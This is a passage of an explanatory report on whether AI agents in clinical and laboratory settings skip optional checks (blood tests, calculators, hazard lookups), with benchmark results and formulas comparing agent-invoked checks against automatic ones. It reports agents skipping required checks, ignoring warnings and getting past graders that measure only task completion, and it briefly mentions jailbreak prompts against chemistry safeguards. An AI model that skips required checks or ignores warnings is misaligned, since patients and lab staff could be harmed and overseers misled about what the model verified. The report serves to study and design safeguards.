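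The benchmark's grader accepted 587 of the 1,260 runs. Ghafouri then applied a stricter program that checks each step, including whether the agent looked at the relevant blood test before deciding that no order was necessary. In nine of the accepted runs, two by gpt-oss-120B and seven by Qwen3-32B, the agent had not checked the test. The agents were right to order nothing, but they had no evidence for it and would have been just as likely to order nothing for a patient whose magnesium was dangerously low.

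Among runs whose tasks require a blood test, the skip rate must be higher than 1.5% (9 of 587), because the 587 runs include tasks that don't require one. The figure also leaves out runs that the grader rejected. Across all 1,260 runs, 25% broke at least one of the program's rules, and missing laboratory checks were among the most common problems.

Ghafouri also tested which grading methods would catch a skipped check, by taking 38 correct runs and deleting the request for the blood test while leaving the order in place. The benchmark's grader accepted all 38. Language-model judges that were given only the final answer could not tell the altered runs from the originals. When six judges were given the full record, including the data the system had returned, a majority flagged 95% of the altered runs, and the rule-based program flagged them all. Because Ghafouri made the deletions, the results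 don't measure how often agents skip checks, but they show that a developer who measures only task completion could miss every skipped check.

Agents that talk to patients can also skip checks that nobody asked for. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) reports that the main way such agents fell short on helpfulness was by completing the request without checking the patient's other medicines, conditions or history. For example, an agent might not warn a patient who takes a common type of antidepressant that some cough medicines can interact dangerously with it. The strongest models gave this kind of advice several times more often than the mid-range ones, and the weakest open models rarely gave it.

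Nearly all the agents still had pass rates of 89% to 100% for helpfulness. The benchmark scores the quality of the help and doesn't count lookups. An agent that failed to mention the interaction might have read the patient's list of medicines or never opened it.

### Medical calculators and recalled formulas

Doctors use many formulas and scoring systems, for instance to estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack. According to *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, a narrative review, Goodell and colleagues found that purpose-built calculators cut wrong answers on such calculations from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based agents and from 88% to 16% for LLaMA-based agents.

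With a gap that wide, even occasional skips raise the error rate substantially. If the GPT agent skipped the calculator on a random 10% of questions and kept its unaided error rate on those, its overall error rate would be 0.9 × 4.8% + 0.1 × 64% = 10.7%, more than twice the rate with no skips.

*MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models seek such help on their own. Its 118 clinical scenarios each have a doctor ask a loosely worded question, such as how high a patient's risk is, without naming a formula. The agent must choose suitable medical calculators, query a database for the patient's details, and work out the results. It has no ready-made calculators, but it can search the web for their rules and run the arithmetic in Python.

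The table shows the average number of calls per scenario for some of the 23 models they tested and one they trained. The last column is their measure of how many calculations were right.

| Model | Python calls | Web searches | Correct calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.93 | 0.08 | 33.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.68 | 0.10 | 27.8% |
| GPT-5 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 26.7% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.65 | 0.92 | 26.5% |
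| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.41 | 0.08 | 1.0% |
| CalcMate-30B (trained to use tools) | 8.21 | 8.49 | 20.1% |

GPT-5 averaged 0.06 Python calls per scenario, so it used no Python in at least 94% of them. Claude Opus 4.5 answered at least 92% of the scenarios without a web search. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each queried the patient database about five times per scenario, so they looked up the patient's details but relied on recall for the calculator's rules. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a marked reluctance to use outside tools for calculation.

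The agents didn't always need Python, since many clinical scores just add up a few points. GPT-5 made almost no Python calls and got nearly as many calculations right as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which averaged 1.68 calls per scenario. Llama-3.1-70B called Python more than three times per scenario but got almost everything wrong, because it had chosen only about 12% of the right calculators.

The missing web searches may matter more. Zhu and colleagues report that models handled common calculators adequately but did much worse on less common ones, whose rules they could not reliably recall. Searching for the rules is most useful for these rarer calculators, but a model that recalls the rules imprecisely may not detect that it needs to search.

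Training made models call their tools far more often. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models on examples of looking up every calculator, querying the database and running the arithmetic in code. The larger model, CalcMate-30B, made about eight calls of each kind per scenario. It got 20.1% of calculations right, compared with 6.0% for the untrained model it appears to be based on. The examples also taught it to plan clinical work step by step, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra calls alone. CalcMate-30B still got fewer calculations right than GPT-5, which made far fewer calls.

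### How reliable is recall on laboratory hazards?

The available scores suggest that models know laboratory hazards less well than an experienced chemist does, so a skipped lookup may matter. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested about 32 models on 164 laboratory tasks, using pictures from a robot's cameras at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. The tasks range from harmless to ones the model should refuse outright. The model answers multiple-choice questions, then describes in its own words what is unsafe, what could go wrong and what the robot should do.

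| | Multiple choice, overall | Multiple choice, perception | Multiple choice, reasoning | Open-ended safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 92.0% | 88.4% | 98.2% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 69.3% | 91.5% | 53.7% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 77.1% | 70.5% | 88.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 51.2% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 63.7% | 90.0% | 41.7% |

All four models did much worse when they had to identify hazards themselves than when they could choose from a list. A laboratory agent usually has to identify hazards itself, so a developer who relied on multiple-choice results would overestimate how safe it is to let the agent work from recall.

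The scores depend on how well the models interpreted the pictures as well as on their chemical knowledge. GPT-5.2 came within 7 percentage points of the humans on reasoning about hazards but fell 19 points short on perception, which includes recognising hazard symbols and transparent glassware. Some of its errors on the open-ended questions probably came from failing to see a bottle, and a chemical database wouldn't have corrected those. Newer models may do better than the ones in the table.

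*LabSafety Bench*, an earlier benchmark with 3,128 items, also covers laboratory safety. According to Sun, Chi and colleagues, it does not put the model in a robot's position or test whether it refuses unsafe instructions.

*LABSHIELD* measures what models recognise in a scene and plan to do about it, not whether they consult a hazard database. The chemistry and clinical studies count or estimate missed calls to databases, calculators and patient records, but none counts how often a laboratory agent skips a hazard lookup. The 12.5% for GPT-4 in cancer care and the 31% for DeepSeek-V4 on open questions come from different tasks, prompts and definitions of need, so neither is a sound estimate of that rate.

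## What happens when a hazard check is left to the agent?

An optional check is a safety tool that runs only if the model calls it, while an automatic check is run by the harness regardless of what the model does. If the model skips an optional check, it can catch the hazard only from recall. In an illustrative calculation with 50 hazardous procedures, a skip rate of 15% roughly doubles the number of missed hazards, from 2.5 to 5.1.

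Developers of laboratory agents have built hazard checks that the agent chooses to run and checks that run automatically, sometimes in the same system. The automatic checks also have gaps, since some run only for certain requests or tools and others cover the equipment but not the chemistry.

### ChemCrow's three safety tools

*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) presents ChemCrow, an agent built on GPT-4 with 18 tools. It can plan a synthesis and, with the user's permission, run it on a robotic platform.

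ChemCrow's controlled-chemical check compares a molecule's registry number with international lists of chemical weapons and their precursors. Its explosives check looks up the molecule's hazard classification in PubChem. Both run automatically when a user requests a synthesis. A match on the controlled lists stops the run, while an explosive produces a warning or an error. When a user asked about a molecule similar to nitroglycerin, ChemCrow stopped with a warning before it planned a synthesis.

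ChemCrow also has a general safety summary tool, which covers risks to the operator, handling advice, environmental harm and legal controls. It is the tool most likely to prevent an accident with an ordinary solvent, yet Bran and colleagues describe no automatic trigger for it. The prompt instructs the agent to check safety information before going further, but GPT-4 apparently has to select this tool as it would any other.

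Even when the summary runs, part of it may come from recall, because GPT-4 is allowed to fill in points missing from PubChem if it says that it has done so. The log would record a completed lookup either way.

The paper also doesn't make entirely clear what "automatically" means for the other two checks. It refers to hard-coded guidelines and a workflow that ChemCrow follows on every prompt, but also to safety instructions that the agent must follow. GPT-4 cannot skip the checks if ordinary code starts them, but it can if the prompt merely tells it to start them. Every ranked model in ToolFailBench skipped some tools despite an instruction not to answer from memory.

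In either case, the checks depend on something recognising that the user wants a synthesis. A question about whether two bottles of waste can go into the same container isn't a request for a synthesis, so it might never trigger them.

### Checks that depend on a label or a plan

*SciToolAgent* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with more than 500 tools for biology, chemistry and materials science. A planner chooses a sequence of tools, and an executor runs them. A safety module in the executor compares molecules and proteins in the tools' inputs and outputs with databases of known hazards. The planner doesn't have to request this comparison.

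To save time, the module checks only the tools that the developers marked as high-risk. It would not check a high-risk tool that they had mislabeled, however careful the planner was.

For each molecule, the module computes

similarity = (Tanimoto + Dice + cosine) / 3

against every entry in the database, and flags the molecule if the highest result exceeds 0.95. The three coefficients compare lists of structural features, and each equals 1 when the lists are identical. Suppose two molecules have 50 features each and share 45 of them. The Tanimoto coefficient divides the shared features by all the distinct ones (45/55 = 0.82), while the Dice and cosine coefficients both come to 45/50 = 0.90. The average is 0.87, so the module would not flag the molecule. The two would have to share at least 49 features to exceed the threshold, which makes the module more like a lookup of known substances than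 a judgement about new ones.

*Controlling Risks of AI in Chemical Science with Agents* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2023) presents SciGuard, a system that stands between users and chemistry software to prevent misuse. It combines an automatic check with checks left to the model. Before the agent receives a request, other software retrieves relevant laws and regulations and adds them to the text, so the model can't skip this step. The model then plans which toxicity predictors and other scientific tools to use.

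The automatic retrieval seems to help with legal questions. GPT-4 alone answered 48 of 70 multiple-choice questions about chemical law correctly, ChemCrow answered 49, and SciGuard with GPT-4 answered 59. SciGuard's score dropped when He and colleagues removed the retrieval step. That test compares automatic lookup with no lookup, so it doesn't show how SciGuard would have done if the model had decided when to consult the law.

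### Limits outside the model

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments and machines run them. *Safe-SDL*, a framework published in February 2026, places the safety limits for such a laboratory outside the planning model. The agent submits a request. Separate software then reserves the equipment, simulates the action and tests the result against the limits, and only requests that pass reach the hardware.

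A further layer adjusts commands while the hardware runs. It chooses the command closest to the agent's own that satisfies

d*h*/d*t* + γ*h* ≥ 0,

where *h* is the remaining safety margin and γ determines how quickly that margin may shrink. Suppose a heating bath must stay below 80 °C and is now at 76 °C, so *h* is 4. If γ is 0.5 per minute, the temperature may rise by at most 2 °C per minute. An agent that asks for 5 °C per minute gets 2, and the permitted rate continues to fall as the bath approaches 80 °C.

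The agent cannot skip this calculation, but the result is reliable only if the limit is correct. If the flask contains a substance that decomposes at 60 °C and nobody has entered that limit, the software will allow the bath to heat past 60 °C. *Safe-SDL* includes chemical compatibility among the limits a developer can set, so the design can cover such hazards if someone supplies the rules.

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (November 2026), Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues tested external limits on an agent using a real instrument. The agent chose which samples to measure in a search for the best oxidant for making a dye. A researcher first approved the measurement method, the samples and the number of injections into the instrument. Software then checked every request against those limits.

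The agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 requests, none because of a chemical hazard. Three duplicated an earlier call, three concerned samples already in the queue, and two conflicted with another session on the instrument. Two more tried to create a campaign that already existed, one came when the queue was full, and one came before the researcher had enabled the agent.

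Liu and colleagues call their checks "operational rather than chemical" because the software controls which actions reach the instrument but does not assess whether an experiment is dangerous. They suggest that a separate chemical-safety agent could assess hazards before the researcher approves a campaign.

In this campaign, people designed and prepared all the reactions, so they could consider the hazards themselves. The researchers next plan to develop an agent that also chooses which reaction to prepare. The agent in this campaign submitted 13 samples during the longest gap between the researcher's messages, which lasted almost eight and a half hours. If a future agent prepared reactions over such a period, there might be nobody present to notice that it had skipped an optional hazard check.

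Google's VERID system goes further in one respect, since its limits include rules about chemical compatibility. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, in which every block of commands must pass a simulation before a robot runs it. In one test, the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips, which span 72.0 mm, into a trough 71.2 mm long. The simulator rejected the move, and the agent changed its plan to use seven tips. The paper's three case studies used only dyes and water, so they provide no evidence about how well the compatibility rules detect hazards.

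### How many hazards would an optional check miss?

The number of missed hazards depends on four quantities. *H* is the number of hazardous procedures, and *s* is the share of them on which the agent skips the check. The agent catches a share *r* of the hazards from recall when it skips the check, and the check catches a share *c* when it runs.

The agent skips the check on *H* × *s* procedures and misses 1 − *r* of the hazards there. The check runs on the remaining *H* × (1 − *s*) procedures and misses 1 − *c* of those hazards. The expected number of missed hazards is therefore

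*H* × [*s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)].

This assumes that the agent acts on every warning it receives and that recall adds nothing when the check runs.

As an illustration, let *H* = 50, *s* = 0.15, *r* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.95. None of these values was measured for a laboratory agent. The agent skips the check on 7.5 procedures and misses 3.0 hazards. On the other 42.5 procedures, the check misses 2.1, for a total of about 5.1. An automatic check is never skipped, so it misses 50 × 0.05 = 2.5.

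The difference between the two totals simplifies to

*H* × *s* × (*c* − *r*),

or 50 × 0.15 × 0.35 ≈ 2.6 hazards. Making the check automatic reduces missed hazards only if the check catches more than the agent's recall would have caught on the same procedures. The benefit therefore depends on *which* procedures the agent skips.

Suppose 40 of the 50 procedures are familiar, and the model's recall catches 70% of their hazards. The other ten are unfamiliar, and recall catches only 20% of theirs. The average over all 50 is still 60%. The table shows how the total changes when the agent skips the same number of checks on different procedures.

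| How the check runs | Recall on skipped procedures | Missed hazards out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically, on every procedure | – | 2.5 |
| Optional, skips only on familiar procedures | 70% | 4.4 |
| Optional, skips spread evenly | 60% | 5.1 |
| Automatically, but on only 80% of procedures | 60% | 6.0 |
| Optional, skips only on unfamiliar procedures | 20% | 8.1 |
| No check | 60% | 20.0 |

The fourth row represents an automatic check with a narrow trigger, such as a request for a synthesis or a tool with a high-risk label. It assumes that the agent relies on recall for the remaining 20% of procedures. This design misses more hazards than an optional check that the agent skips evenly across procedures, even though none of its misses come from the model skipping the check. Developers therefore need to know how many hazardous procedures trigger an automatic check before they rely on it.

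### Why overconfidence makes an average misleading

If a model decides whether to call the check by estimating its own chance of being right, accurate estimates limit the damage, because the model then skips the check mostly on procedures it knows well, as in the second row of the table. An overconfident model also skips the check on procedures it knows badly.

Skipped checks are spread more evenly across procedures if the model overestimates its recall by a similar amount on all of them, but concentrate on unfamiliar procedures if the overestimate is largest there, which is plausible for hazards. A model that has learned that concentrated acids are dangerous has a reason to look them up. If it hasn't learned that two reagents react violently, it may treat the procedure as routine and skip the check.

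There is some evidence of this pattern outside chemistry. Zeng and colleagues found that some models often made no tool calls on mathematics problems they rarely solved. In Cheng and colleagues' arithmetic test, Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator slightly less often on problems that needed it than on problems that didn't. If the skips come from a knowing-doing gap and have little to do with the model's estimate, they could be spread more evenly.

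An average skip rate does not show the difference. The agent that skips the check only on unfamiliar procedures skips it on 15% of all 50 procedures, but on 75% of the ten where it most needs it. A developer who combined the 15% with the average recall of 60% would expect 5.1 missed hazards instead of 8.1.

The average could look even better if the laboratory also required checks on 950 harmless procedures and the agent made all of them. Its skip rate over all 1,000 required checks would be only 0.75%, with the same 7.5 skips on hazardous procedures. A developer should therefore report the skip rate for unfamiliar hazards separately, and include the severity of each hazard if a few could do far more harm than the rest.

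### Can skip rates from finance or trivia stand in for hazard checks?

The illustrative 15% skip rate is within the range of 11.8% to 28.5% that Soni measured in ToolFailBench. If skips are spread evenly, the formula gives 4.6 missed hazards at the low end of that range and 7.5 at the high end. These results show how sensitive the total is to the skip rate, but they don't predict what a laboratory agent would do.

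Agents may skip their tools more often on hazard questions than on finance questions. Share prices change constantly, but the hazards of a common solvent change little and appear in many training texts, so a model can give a plausible answer without a lookup. Recalled hazards will also be right more often than recalled share prices, so a higher skip rate need not mean proportionally more missed hazards.

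Users also rarely ask for the check itself. Someone who asks for a share price will notice if the answer doesn't include one, but someone who asks for a procedure can get a complete one even if the agent never looked up the hazards. In much the same way, the benchmark's grader missed the skipped blood tests in Ghafouri's simulated hospital.

Other factors could make agents skip the check less often. Developers train many models to be cautious about dangerous chemicals, so mention of an obviously toxic one may prompt a lookup or a refusal. A clear instruction can also help, as it did with Vercel's coding agent.

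Trivia results are even harder to apply to hazard checks. Cheng and colleagues calculate their skip rates on factual questions using the reliability definition of need. A laboratory that requires a lookup for every reagent uses the designer's definition, so its skip rate would have a different denominator.

The safest inference from the other fields is that a developer should not assume a skip rate of zero, even with a clear instruction. Measuring the actual rate requires testing the same model, prompt and harness on hazardous procedures. Roughly 300 runs without a skip are needed to be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, because an agent with a 1% skip rate would still complete 300 independent hazardous cases without a skip about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

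### Comparing optional and automatic checks

In a small comparison, Ding and colleagues asked three agents about the reaction of phenol with chlorine. SciToolAgent's safety module identified the product as hazardous, and the agent warned about its toxicity. The other two, ReAct and Reflexion, are general agent designs in which the model chooses its next step as it goes. Both predicted the outcome of the reaction, but neither ran a safety check or identified the product as toxic.

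This result fits the idea that models skip optional checks, but it comes from a single reaction. The agents also plan their work differently, and it is unclear whether ReAct and Reflexion could have called the same safety module. A fairer test would use the same model, prompt and module, and change only whether the model or the harness starts the check.

Two experiments on other tasks come closer to that design. Phi-4 did much worse on Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's molecule questions when it had to call the chemistry program itself than when the harness supplied the result. Vercel's coding agent also did worse when it could choose whether to open the documentation than when it was always given an index. Both did worse because they often didn't get the information.

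Neither experiment involved hazards. The benefit also depends on the quality of the tool, since some of the searches that Wu and colleagues forced made answers worse.

### Do automatic checks take too long?

Ding and colleagues cite time as their reason for checking only high-risk tools. The concern is reasonable when an agent works entirely in software. At ten seconds per lookup, checking 100,000 candidate molecules one after another would take more than eleven days.

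The delay matters much less for physical experiments. When Liu and colleagues replayed their campaign with a simulated instrument, they assumed 15 minutes for each measurement. A ten-second lookup before each of eight measurements would add 80 seconds to two hours of work, or about 1%. *Safe-SDL* expects simplified models to verify routine operations in less than a second and reserves slower, more detailed simulations for risky ones.

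A developer can therefore skip the hazard check during early screening and run it when a plan is about to reach the hardware. The harness can also pass the result to the model only if the check finds a hazard. This avoids filling the model's input with irrelevant material, which is one way a compulsory search can make an answer worse.

### False alarms

Because most procedures are harmless, even a fairly accurate check can raise many false alarms. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 procedures, of which 50 are hazardous, and the check flags 95% of the hazardous ones and 5% of the harmless ones. It would raise 47.5 correct alarms and 47.5 false ones, so half of its alarms would be false.

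Leaving the check to the agent is a poor way to reduce false alarms. If the agent skips 15% of all checks at random, it avoids about 7.1 false alarms but misses about 2.6 more hazards. That is worthwhile only if a false alarm is more than about a third as bad as a missed hazard, which is clearly not the case when a false alarm takes a few minutes of a chemist's time and a missed hazard could start a fire.

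False alarms can do more harm if they stop legitimate work or teach people to dismiss warnings. He et al. note that a toxic chemical may have a proper use, such as making insecticides, and list restricting safe substances among the errors that need further study. *Safe-SDL* warns that operators become less vigilant when an interface presents too much information.

One remedy is to match the response to the hazard. ChemCrow stops when a molecule is on a chemical-weapons list, while SciToolAgent warned its user about the toxic product and called for careful handling. A laboratory could send uncertain cases to a chemist and automatically stop only a short list of banned procedures.

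### Hazards that no list covers

A check against a list can miss anything not on it. He and colleagues report that ChemCrow helped a user plan a synthesis of a controlled drug after running its checks for chemical weapons and explosives. Running those checks more reliably would not have helped, because they weren't designed to cover drugs.

Lists of single substances also omit dangerous combinations. Bleach and ammonia are both common cleaning products, but together they release toxic gas. A check that looks up each one separately may return only routine handling advice.

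Simulations have a similar limit. In an early VERID test, a robot was supposed to halve the concentration of several dyes at each of 11 steps. The commands passed the mandatory simulation, but the robot pipetted at the bottom of each well, where dense dye had settled. For three of the four dyes, each step reduced the concentration by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5. If this had continued through all 11 steps, the last well would have been roughly 24 to 51 times as concentrated as intended. The error did no harm with dye but could have been serious with a toxic reagent.

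In the formula, poor coverage means a low value of *c*. A check that catches only half of 50 hazards misses 25, while recall that catches 60% misses 20, so replacing recall with this check would make the laboratory less safe.

An automatic check doesn't have to replace recall, however. The agent can still raise a concern about a procedure that has passed. If the two miss hazards independently, the number missed by both is

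*H* × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *r*).

This reduces the number of missed hazards from 25 to 10 for the check that catches half of them, and from 2.5 to 1 for the check that catches 95%. The real improvement will be smaller if the model and the database miss the same hazards, for example because both lack data on a new compound.

If the check finds no hazard, the agent might also become less careful, much as search made Xuan and colleagues' model more confident in its wrong answers. Reporting "not found on these lists" would therefore be safer than reporting "safe".

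### Warnings that the agent or a person ignores

A hazard check prevents nothing if the agent runs it and ignores the warning. Suppose each ignored warning counts as a missed hazard. If an agent ignored 3% of warnings, about the median rate for ignored results in ToolFailBench, the illustrative laboratory would miss 3.9 hazards with an automatic check instead of 2.5. At 30%, close to the rate for the worst model in that benchmark, it would miss almost 17.

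An agent may also misread a correct result. Bran and colleagues had ChemCrow repeat one task five times. Its tools predicted the right reaction products every time, but in two runs the agent misidentified one product and drew the wrong conclusion about the reaction. A misread hazard report could likewise lead to a wrong decision, even though the log would show a successful check.

Software that blocks the action solves this problem better than a warning does. When Liu and colleagues' agent tried to start a measurement before it had permission, the software refused the request. The agent then posted the request in a shared workspace for the researcher. The measurement would not have run even if the agent had ignored the refusal.

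People can still get around such a block. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher wanted to raise the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was written directly to the database, bypassing the approval step. A hazard limit would be just as easy to change if the database accepted direct edits.

### Will stronger models still need the check?

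Stronger models may know more hazards and call the check more reliably. Results from He et al. give this idea some support. The study scored answers to potentially harmful chemistry requests from 1 to 5, where 5 is the safest. The jailbreak requests among them are worded to get around a model's safety training.

| Base model | Ordinary harmful requests, model alone | Ordinary harmful requests, with SciGuard | Jailbreaks, model alone | Jailbreaks, with SciGuard |
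|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.89 | 5.00 | 4.33 | 5.00 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 4.98 | 5.00 | 3.60 | 4.88 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.63 | 4.91 | 2.85 | 3.43 |

On ordinary harmful requests, SciGuard helped the weaker Mixtral more than GPT-4 and Gemini, which had little room to improve. On jailbreaks, it helped Gemini the most, although Gemini had the best score on ordinary requests without SciGuard. A model's score on ordinary requests was therefore a poor guide to how much protection it needed against jailbreaks. Mixtral remained vulnerable even with SciGuard, perhaps because SciGuard relies on the underlying model to plan its response.

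These scores concern deliberate misuse, while a skipped hazard check could cause an accident without any bad intent. SciGuard also adds safety instructions, tools and retrieved laws at once, so the gains can't be credited to its automatic step. All three models are now old, and GPT-4's score on jailbreaks may be unusually low because the researchers had discarded prompts that it handled perfectly.

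The newer models in *LABSHIELD* still scored well below humans at identifying laboratory hazards, though partly because they misread pictures.

By the formula, an automatic check would make little difference for a model that rarely skipped the check and had good recall when it did. If the model skipped the check on 5% of hazardous procedures and its recall caught 90% of the hazards in those, an automatic check that catches 95% would prevent one missed hazard in every 400 hazardous procedures. If recall caught only 20% of the hazards in the skipped procedures, the automatic check would prevent about one in every 27.
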